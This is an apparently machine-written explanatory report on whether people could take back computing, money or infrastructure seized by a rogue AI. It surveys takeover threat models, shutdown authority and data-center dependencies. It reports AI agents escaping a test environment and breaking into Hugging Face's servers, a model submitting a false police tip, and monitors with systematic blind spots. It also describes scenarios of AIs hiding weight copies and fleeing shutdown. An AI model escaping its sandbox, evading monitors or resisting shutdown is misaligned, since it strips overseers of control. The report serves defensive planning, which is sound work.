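# Could humans physically take back resources seized by an AI?

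## What it means to reverse a partial seizure by an AI

In a partial seizure, an AI system acting against its operators' wishes gains control of some computing power, money or infrastructure, but people keep most of the world's resources and institutions, including the armies, courts, banks and power companies. People could try to take back what they had lost by cutting the electricity to a data center, freezing an account, confiscating chips or, at the extreme, bombing a building. The attempt might fail if the AI has copied itself elsewhere or controls something that people are unwilling to switch off.

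Governments and researchers call such events "loss of control", but they disagree on whether the term covers events that people can undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reserves it for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a slightly broader definition, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Whether people could take resources back depends mostly on which of those two conditions they faced.

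### What an AI needs in order to run

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Running the model means turning text or an image into numbers and repeatedly combining them with the weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run a copy. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so there is no secret file to guard.

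Running the file takes much more than storing it. Specialised chips do the arithmetic, and a terabyte is more than a typical AI chip can hold in memory, so several chips share the model and exchange partial results for every word it produces. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so if the cooling pumps and fans stop, the chips slow down and then switch themselves off. Cables connect the servers to each other and to the outside world. Without the outside connection, an AI can still compute, but it cannot move money, send commands to a machine elsewhere or copy itself to outside machines. People keep all of this running by replacing failed parts, repairing the cooling and taking delivery of fuel for the backup generators.

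Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, sorts these needs into five "survival dependencies" in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026): data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production, and the generation and distribution of power. Gruetzemacher argues that an AI operating at global scale would need all five, though some of them could be enough for survival in one place or region. The list is ordered roughly by how much collateral damage shutting each one down would cause, from data centers (the least) to power (the most). It includes no figures for how much of each an AI would need. The robots belong to a later stage of technology, since human technicians now do most of the maintenance. Only a self-sufficient AI, with machines to maintain, power and copy it indefinitely, could do without those technicians.

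Every dependency except the weights offers people a possible physical chokepoint, meaning a place or supply that the AI needs and that people can reach and shut off, such as a substation, a fuel line or a chip factory. An AI with network access and somewhere to send the file can copy its weights exactly. People who want to undo a seizure therefore have to deal with both heavy equipment that stays in place and weights that may have been copied elsewhere.

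### Containment, eradication and recapture

A reversal is complete when people have ended the AI's control of the resources it seized and the AI cannot soon regain that control. Several achievements can count towards this.

Containment stops an AI from spreading or acting further without removing it. Engineers who pull a data center's outside network cables have contained the AI inside, even if it goes on computing. Eradication eliminates every copy outside human control that works or could be restored, such as by wiping each hacked server and its backup drives. Recapture means getting a seized resource back in usable condition, as when a bank returns stolen money to its owner or grid operators regain their control system with the power still on. An air strike that destroys a data center stops the AI from using it but isn't recapture, because the data center is no longer usable.

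The order of the steps also matters. The US standards agency NIST has long advised organisations to handle computer break-ins through containment, eradication and recovery, and Gruetzemacher builds on that sequence. He argues that if the authorities restore power and networks while a copy survives, they return to roughly the situation they started in. He imagines an AI that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When the emergency appears to be over, the program reassembles the AI, which now has information about how its first attempt failed. This is a thought experiment, and Gruetzemacher allows that such a scattered system might be hopelessly slow, but it shows why eradication has to include copies that are not running.

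People can also lose a resource that no AI ends up holding. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without an AI gaining any. A wrecked power grid would fit that description, whether the AI or the people fighting it did the damage.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm, but less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US national risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in an outcome such as human extinction. Most partial seizures worth worrying about would fall into the bounded category.

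The evidence behind these categories is thin. Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works and judged only 12 concrete enough to estimate in dollars, from $30 billion to $550 trillion. They then plotted the 12 by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm, but used the same dollar estimate for both axes. The chart therefore cannot show whether a very damaging event might be quick to stop, which is what matters for reversing a seizure.

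### Between a trillion dollars of damage and disempowerment

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out the best-known step-by-step argument for catastrophic risk from AI, and the argument allows for seizures that people reverse. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a probability for each of its six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming the earlier ones are true.

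| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Capable AI that makes plans and understands power becomes possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| 3. Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
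| 5. This scales to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the separate premises. He asks readers not to rely heavily on any of the numbers. His result ranged from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones.

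Reversing a partial seizure means stopping AI power-seeking after it has caused a trillion dollars of damage (Carlsmith's premise 4) but before it disempowers humanity (premise 5). A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith sees a very big difference between that and everyone losing power for good. His original figures give a probability of about 13.5% that the first four premises all hold. Humanity is then disempowered in roughly 5.4% of cases overall and not in the other 8.1%, so he thought a disaster that stopped short of disempowerment was more likely. The 8.1% includes successful reversals, but also AIs that fail without human intervention and standoffs that nobody wins.

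Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean stopping an AI's bid for power. His examples range from trivial, where a lab notices that its system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down, to very hard, where an AI has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

He thinks it plausible that AI failures will grow more severe, with systems stealing money, seizing infrastructure or manipulating people on a large scale, and that people will still contain them. He thinks this partly because turning ambition into power is hard for an AI, as it is for people. New chips come from factories that cost billions of dollars. Large industrial projects are difficult to hide, and hacking has to beat the defenses in place at the time, which people may have strengthened with AI. A system that outperforms the best individual worker may still lose to a large organisation with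 good tools.

The other part is the response after an incident. Beyond early warning shots in weak systems, each serious failure could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and even bans that would have seemed unthinkable before. Carlsmith points to nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back after high-profile accidents.

These corrective feedback loops could fail if AI capabilities grow so quickly that people get little practice on small failures before they meet a large one. They could also fail if people keep stopping individual systems without fixing what makes such systems seek power, so that incidents continue and get worse. If safer AI costs more or does less, careful developers will fall behind careless ones, and so will defenders who use only AI they can trust. Some misbehavior may also stay hidden after deployment.

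Carlsmith also considers what happens if people cannot correct a seizure, or could but will not accept the damage involved. For example, the AI might have so many backup copies that removing them would mean shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. Humans might then end up sharing power with the AI. He calls this situation dire and doubts that it would last, since an AI with long-term goals would have reason to keep increasing its share. In this report's terms, this is a failed reversal, even though humanity has not been disempowered.

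In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales finds a gap in the usual reasoning that an AI's gains in power would be humanity's loss. People who expect AI to seek power mostly mean the capacity to get things done, which Bales calls power-to. An agent can gain power-to without anyone else losing any, as when a researcher grows rich from a cure that also benefits patients. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, and when it is illegitimate, someone else always loses by it.

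An AI that seizes a data center takes something from its owner, but that loss is far from the outcomes Bales has in mind, in which AI systems dominate people, deprive them of the means to build decent lives, or leave humanity with no say over civilization's direction. He argues that getting from a seizure to those outcomes requires strong further claims: that the AI's goals are so broad that more resources are always better, that it is much more capable than people at the relevant tasks, that people have handed a great deal of power to systems like it, and that force serves it better than trade. Bales does not think every one of these claims must hold for the worst outcome to occur, and he regards the existing arguments for them as speculative.

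Bales suggests that an AI has reason to control people only if its abilities lie in a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to overpower humans but still needs their labor or is threatened by their interference. He is unsure that the zone exists, because any system able to overpower people might no longer face a threat from them. A reversible partial seizure requires a similar zone at a slightly lower level of ability, where the AI can take a data center but still depends on things that people can shut off.

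### Five conditions for a reversal

For people to reverse a partial seizure, five things have to be true:

1. People notice in time.
2. Someone with authority acts.
3. People can find and reach the hardware.
4. No remnant can regrow.
5. People will bear the cost.

If all five conditions hold, the reversal should succeed. If one doesn't, the attempt fails at a recognisable point. For instance, a technician may spot strange activity but have no right to cut off a paying customer, or a court may order the seizure of servers that nobody can locate. If a remnant survives, people have at best contained the AI, and they must keep containing it indefinitely.

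Ways of reversing a partial seizure differ greatly in how much they disrupt. Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes. The mildest disrupts no more than a single data center. The middle class restricts whole cloud regions, networks or fleets of robots. The most drastic shuts down power and production, and he expects it to interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Because of that harm, a government might never order the most drastic response, even if it would order the mildest within the hour.

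Suppose that each condition has an 80% chance of holding and that the conditions are independent. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For that chance to reach 50%, each condition would need a probability of about 87%.

In reality the conditions affect each other, and early notice probably matters most. People who catch an AI on its first day face fewer copies and a less disruptive shutdown, which is easier to get permission for. Suppose early notice has an 80% chance, and each of the other four conditions has a 95% chance of holding after early notice but only a 20% chance after late notice. Each condition still holds 80% of the time overall, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8. But the chance that all five hold together is 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or about 65%, roughly double the earlier figure.

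Dependence between the conditions can also make reversal less likely. Shutting down networks makes it harder for remnants to spread but raises the cost. Waiting for solid proof makes it easier to get authority but leaves less time to act. An AI that plans ahead would also look for a moment when at least one condition fails. In the worst case, no two conditions fail together, so five 20% chances of failure add up to 100% and no reversal succeeds. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding, the chance of reversal could therefore be anywhere from zero to 80%. The 33% figure assumes that the conditions are independent.

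Multiplying the probabilities of steps also introduces a bias. Carlsmith warns that people struggle to imagine the earlier premises of an argument as true, so they underestimate how correlated the premises are, and that each added premise tends to lower the total. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that his breakdown of the problem may make estimates of the danger too low. With the five conditions, the same bias would instead underestimate people's chance of success, since that is what the product measures. A seizure could also end with some conditions unmet, for example because the AI runs out of money to rent chips.

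The review's preferred question is how humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which is harder than reversing a single seizure. If people had a 90% chance of reversing each seizure, independently of the others, they would have only about a 35% chance of reversing ten in a row.

### Four example cases

Four invented cases make the conditions easier to test. None describes a real incident, and the numbers are round ones.

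In the rented compute case, an AI agent steals $50 million and uses it to rent chips from three cloud companies under false names. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the money pays for about 1,900 chips for a year, or about 23,000 for a month. The cloud companies never lose possession of their hardware and can close an account in minutes. It is harder to identify the agent's accounts and close them at all three companies before it moves from one to another. On the scale that Stix and colleagues use, a theft of this dollar value counts only as a deviation, which they describe as relatively easy to contain. Whether that description fits this theft depends on what the agent does with the chips.

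In the captured data center case, an AI controls one large data center that belongs to the company that developed it. The AI decides which computing jobs run and what the monitoring screens show. Employees know where the hardware is and can reach the electrical switches, but it is uncertain whether they can trust their screens, whether managers will halt the company's main business, and whether a copy of the weights already exists elsewhere. People would have to act during what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", the short period after a capable system has escaped its operators' control but before it has built up spare copies.

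In the power grid case, people need the seized resource more than the AI does. An AI controls the software that runs a regional electricity grid, opening and closing circuits and balancing supply against demand. Everyone would notice if it misused that control, and the authorities know where the control rooms are. They could easily deny the AI the grid by disconnecting the software, but if operators can no longer run the equipment by hand, hospitals and water pumps would lose power. This makes it hard for the authorities to recapture the grid.

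In the last case, scattered copies, an AI runs on 20,000 hacked machines in many countries. The machines draw power from thousands of ordinary sockets, so cutting off one substation or cable would not stop them all, and no single government has authority over all of them. An owner could wipe a machine in an afternoon, but most owners don't know their machines have been hacked. A clean-up that reached 99% of the machines would still leave 200 running, and any of these could produce new copies.

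## Noticing a seizure and having the authority to act

Physically taking back resources, for example by cutting a cable or opening a switch, requires four steps. People must notice that something is wrong and identify the cause as an AI rather than a criminal gang, a foreign government or a software fault. Someone with the authority must then decide to stop it, and engineers must carry out that decision on every machine involved. Acting quickly at one step helps little if the next takes weeks.

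AI companies went through all four steps in 2026, on a small scale, and published enough dates to show where the time went.

### Noticing

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. The instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

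Anthropic discovered this and other incidents only in late September, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. It told the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the event. The police had known nothing about it until then, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

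In another incident, which took longer to discover, an Anthropic model sent 20 visa applications through the State Department's public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The first went unnoticed for about four months. Officials processed none of the applications.

Neither episode was a seizure or did much harm, which is probably why nobody looked sooner. The agent in the rented compute case would also be easy to overlook, because it pays its bills on time and its computing looks like any other customer's. Whoever lost the $50 million would report the theft, but that alone would not lead police to three cloud accounts under false names.

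Companies increasingly use AI to monitor AI, with mixed results. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test that Anthropic reported with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The monitor had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. If the misses had been random, with a 50% chance on each trial, only about one attack in a thousand would have been missed all ten times. The misses were evidently systematic, so an AI that found an attack the monitor missed could keep using it.

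### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case involving all four steps took place at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. While OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could find and exploit security flaws, the agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to complete their assigned tests, and OpenAI intended neither the escape nor the break-in. They gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers, which amounted to a small, brief and partial seizure. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26.

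| Date | Event or decision |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised an internal software service. They take the service offline. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
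| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected. |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in another test. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and begins containment. |
| July 23 | Staff report that they have shut down every running version of the main model involved and its close relatives. |
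| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. |
| July 29 | Staff find one more version from the same family and shut it down. |

On June 27 the alarm went off and staff traced it to the right test, but they decided to let the test run, and containment came 23 days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a month before the alarm, another team at the company had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

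The July 5 shutdown dealt with the compromised service. Staff repaired the weaknesses they had found and, two days later, restarted tests with the same kind of agents. Gruetzemacher's warning about restoring systems too early applies here, although there was no hidden copy of the AI and the company itself ran it again.

Hugging Face knew by July 16 that somebody had broken in, and OpenAI read the announcement thinking it might be a victim itself. The alert on July 19 came from later activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not from the break-in. Staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials only while investigating that activity, and these matched credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that a similar lapse in monitoring could matter much more if the target were a bank or a hospital.

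OpenAI stopped the tests the day it learned the cause and shut down nearly everything within three more days. It didn't find the last version, which had seen little use, until July 29, even though it was searching its own computers for its own models.

### Identifying the cause

A government facing a larger attack would have to find the cause without owning the AI or its logs. RAND, an American research organisation, explored that problem in a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of about two hours each, beginning in spring 2025, with different people each time. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

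In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. Nobody knows the agents' goals.

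Before participants knew who was responsible, they found that their best options conflicted, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks.

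Once they learned that AI agents were to blame, participants in all four runs wanted international cooperation, including a private channel to Beijing, and looked for ways to attack the agents, starting by isolating infected data centers. They also wanted to know the AI's goals and how to communicate with it. Many thought the agents had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

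That pessimism partly reflects the scenario, which assumed that the agents had spread around the world. But the scenario also made the task easier by giving participants a definite answer after a week. Real investigators might wait longer or get it wrong. In the power grid case, operators would see trouble within minutes, but a government that blamed a foreign state could spend days close to war while the AI kept control of the grid.

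Some measures make sense whoever is responsible. Participants listed strengthening defenses for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Disconnecting a data center works against a foreign hacker as well as an AI, so a government can order it before knowing which one is responsible.

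Participants worried more about carrying out such orders. They thought the government's ability to shut down vehicles, robots and industrial controls was poor. They did not know which systems were most at risk, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Private companies, some of them abroad, build and run most of this equipment, so officials would need their help at short notice. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks officials needed to request that help.

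### Company shutdown procedures

OpenAI changed its rules after the Hugging Face incident and now expects staff to pause a model's activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm about it is false. The alarms come from AI monitors, which read the reasoning that models write out as they work, along with the actions they take, and look for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around security. The company is extending these monitors to all work in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and it pages them day or night for the most severe alerts.

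On June 27, staff needed a reason to stop the test, whereas under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue. The rule might still have failed that day. The alert was accurate, so a strict reading of the rule would have required a pause. But agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that look like hacking, so a responder could easily have judged the activity normal and dismissed the alert as a false alarm.

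OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. If staff had then followed the rule, the break-in would probably not have happened. But OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident, and the next one may look different.

OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page, and Axios reports that the company ultimately wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Anthropic already does something similar in a narrow setting. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Nobody has to approve these steps, so hesitation cannot delay them. But a false alarm also ends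 legitimate work, which would do much more harm in a product that runs hospital records than in a test.

Customers can buy their own tools for stopping AI agents. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that halts a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials agents need to work. Salesforce says the block holds even against an agent that tries to evade it. But an agent that has copied itself to hardware rented elsewhere would no longer need those credentials.

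Most of these brakes work on computers or accounts that the company still controls. In the captured data center case, the AI controls what the monitoring screens show, so the page alerting staff might never go out. Staff would need an independent sign of trouble, such as an electricity meter reading that doesn't match the reported workload, and to know in advance that they are allowed to act on it.

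### Who may order a shutdown

An operator does not need permission to switch off its own AI. OpenAI stopped its model in July on its own authority, and a cloud company can normally suspend a customer who breaks its terms of service. Governments become important when an operator refuses to act, does not see the problem or has lost control of the machines.

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it can force a company to withdraw a model. Two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that users could get around its safeguards. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that officials spent about 24 hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. When that failed, the Commerce Department used its export control powers.

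Its letter of June 12 required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, and the models returned on July 1.

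The speed is impressive, but the case is weak evidence about a seizure. The worry was that people would misuse the models, and neither model had acted against its operator. The law officials used governs who may access a technology. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have kept both models running for Americans. Above all, the order depended on a company that still controlled its servers and chose to comply.

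The Anthropic export controls directive was also an improvised use of the law. Egan (2026), who has served as a legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A company could gain time by fighting such an order in court, and in a real seizure that delay could also give the AI more time.

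After Anthropic disclosed its incidents in October, the White House task force on advanced AI, called the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies must report such events immediately and repair the damage. Its leaders said this process "is not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not make clear what penalty a company would face for staying silent. A reporting duty can help others learn of an incident sooner only after the company itself has noticed it, which took Anthropic more than two months.

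The EU's AI Act has given the European Commission stronger formal powers since August 2, 2026. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026). Restricting market access can put pressure on a company that wants to sell in the EU, but an AI running on stolen hardware has no product to withdraw. The Act also may not cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which mainly involved an unreleased research model. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

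Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could help notice a seizure. An evaluator on site might have questioned the June 27 decision at OpenAI. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

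All these powers and proposals are directed mainly at companies that develop AI. They fit the captured data center case, where officials can instruct a single owner, but fit the scattered copies case badly, because the 20,000 hacked machines belong to people in many countries who don't develop AI and don't know their machines are running a model. For those machines, officials would need the powers that police already use against ordinary cybercrime, one country at a time.

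### Emergency plans and drills

Participants in RAND's exercise wanted a detailed plan in place before any crisis, with a way to find compromised systems, track them and shut them down. They said the United States had not thought through such a plan or built the means to carry it out. They also asked for prepared instructions on contacting other governments, using force against a non-human opponent, and what to tell the public. They disagreed on the last point. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

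Since the 2025 exercise, the government has created a framework for testing advanced models. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government has not released it, so even the list of covered models is unclear. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework includes a procedure for an AI that is already out of control. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took the improvised June order as further evidence that the country needs more stable regulation.

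OpenAI has published part of its plan for handling misbehaving models. It is adding a protocol to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with severity levels that trigger set responses and a list of teams that must take part. It also promises to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. So in August 2026, after the most serious incident of its kind, OpenAI was still working out who could make these decisions. The published measures mostly cover tests and training on its own computers. If a copy of a model escaped to someone else's machines, OpenAI would need help from people who are not in its plan.

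Governments could start from Gruetzemacher's classes of response, which range from isolating one data center to shutting down power and production. They would still need to decide who chooses between the classes and how much evidence that person needs.

Plans also need practice on real equipment. RAND's exercise was a two-hour discussion, and participants didn't disconnect anything. RAND intends to repeat it with prepared playbooks for participants to criticise, which would improve the decisions but still not test the equipment. With a technical drill, OpenAI might have discovered in advance that its list of running models was incomplete.

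### Whether people would press the button

Even a clear right to shut an AI down is worth little if nobody uses it. Steve Newman makes this argument in Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, which he wrote shortly after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had the formal power to remove Altman, but the pressure that followed forced it to take him back.

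Newman expects the same pressure around a dangerous AI. The people in charge would usually belong to the company that built it, and their money, careers and friendships would depend on keeping it running. Shutting it down would hurt identifiable people, such as customers and shareholders, while the benefit, a lower chance of disaster, would be spread over everyone. A timely shutdown would also prevent the disaster that would have shown it was necessary. If NASA had delayed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, there would have been no explosion to prove that the cold was dangerous, and critics could have called the delay a waste.

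So people wait for one more piece of information. Newman's example is NASA's Artemis I rocket, which managers left on its launch pad as a storm approached because they would have lost time by moving it. By the time the forecast was unmistakable, it was too late to move the rocket. He thinks people would put off a decision about an AI in the same way until someone had to make it in a hurry.

Newman also doubts that people could carry the decision out. To stop GPT-4 in 2023, engineers would have had to find every copy across several products and data centers at both OpenAI and Microsoft, including uncatalogued experiments. A shutdown can also be reversed by accident. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after 16 hours of offensive posts, then accidentally put it back online during testing about a week later. The version that OpenAI overlooked until July 29, 2026 also supports Newman's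 doubt.

One of his readers gives the best reply to his main example. The reader argues that many people supported the board at first because they assumed Altman had done something bad, and that they turned against it only when it became clear that the board could give no real reason. On this view, people would accept a shutdown if those who ordered it could explain why.

The events of 2026 mostly support the reader. White House officials acted against a leading company's new flagship model about a day after a credible warning, and OpenAI stopped its tests on the day it learned what its agents had done. But these decisions were fairly easy because few businesses could have relied on either model yet. OpenAI's main model was an internal prototype with no customers, and the flagship, Fable 5, had been on sale for only a few days. Even so, ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions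 on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reported that by June 15, three days after the government's order took effect, cybersecurity executives were asking for it to be lifted, arguing that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. A model that had been widely used across the economy for years would have many more defenders.

The reader's reply also assumes that people have a convincing reason to act by the time they need one. Newman ends with a short story in which they don't. Engineers find that AI agents have secretly rented large numbers of servers, and they recommend a shutdown. The board wants clearer evidence and gives them 24 hours to investigate. The agents notice that some of their servers have gone offline, realize they need to hide better, and start moving to computers outside the company's control. By the time the engineers get permission, they are fighting copies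 on several cloud services.

Newman proposes giving the shutdown decision to an independent body, probably part of government, with clear criteria set in advance. He compares it to the range safety officer who can destroy a rocket that veers off course, and who doesn't work for the people who want it to reach orbit. He would also have companies build a real off switch, rehearse using it, and keep any AI that might need shutting down out of critical systems. Even with these measures, he considers "we can always shut it down" a very questionable safety plan.

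OpenAI's 30-minute rule follows part of his advice, because staff pause first and look for the full explanation afterwards. But OpenAI's own employees still make the decision, and the rule is easiest to follow when the activity is a test they can restart the next morning.

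## Cutting power and network links to data centers

People are most likely to reach an AI's hardware when it runs in one large building whose address they know. But owners design such buildings to keep running when a supply fails, so cutting the grid connection usually leaves the computers running on batteries and generators.

### How much computing sits in a few known buildings

Epoch AI, a research group, measures AI data centers using satellite images, permits and company filings. Its main measure is IT power, the electricity that the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put SpaceXAI's Memphis site of that name at 946 megawatts in August, with computing capacity equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) placed it second to a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic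 in New Carlisle, at 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI's latest figures put Colossus 2 first again, at 1,246 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

Epoch expects about four in five of these estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 megawatts for the 946-megawatt figure. The estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, going from 421 to 824 megawatts in changes logged between October 28 and November 1, so an emergency plan based on last quarter's list could be badly wrong about a site's size.

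The five largest sites have about 4.4 of the 15.7 gigawatts at the 99 sites Epoch covers, or 28%. In September, Epoch estimated that the 86 sites it then covered held 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. A government could therefore reach a large share of that capacity at fewer than 100 known sites, but more than half of it was at other sites.

Most of the large sites are in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and the latest figure for Colossus 2 would lower that to 5–6%. If an AI were driven out of one of the biggest American sites, few other sites could run it at the same scale.

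### What keeps a data center running

The table is for a site that draws 100 megawatts, about the size at which Epoch starts tracking American data centers. The times are rough assumptions because designs vary considerably.

| Dependency | Who can shut it off | How fast | How long computing continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Power company | Seconds, by remote control | Until backup fuel runs out |
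| Substation | Site electricians or a power company crew | Minutes, once there | Until backup fuel runs out |
| Batteries | Site electricians | Minutes for each hall | Not at all, if they feed the servers directly |
| Generators and fuel | Site staff, fuel suppliers | About half an hour to stop them all | About two days on stored fuel, if only deliveries stop |
| Cooling | Site staff | Minutes | Minutes |
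| Fiber links | Site staff, network carriers | Minutes | Indefinitely |
| Staff | Their employer | An hour or so | Days to weeks, with capacity falling |

An accident in northern Virginia on July 22, 2026 shows why losing the grid doesn't stop the computers. According to Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), a conductor pulled out of its fitting on a high-voltage line at 7:56 a.m. and caused a short circuit. Breakers cut off the line within a twentieth of a second, then tried several times to reconnect it, as designed. Within 24 seconds, data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts had left the grid. The sudden drop in demand pushed up the voltage, and 67 seconds later a second group drawing 1,099 megawatts left.

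PJM, which operates the grid in that region, puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such event in its history. The data centers' own equipment detected abnormal voltage and switched to on-site power without anyone ordering it, and their owners moved them back to grid power within 30 minutes. NERC (2025), which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes a "3 strikes you're out" approach to these settings, in which equipment tolerates a couple of voltage dips and then disconnects. The repeated attempts to reconnect the Virginia line would fit that pattern.

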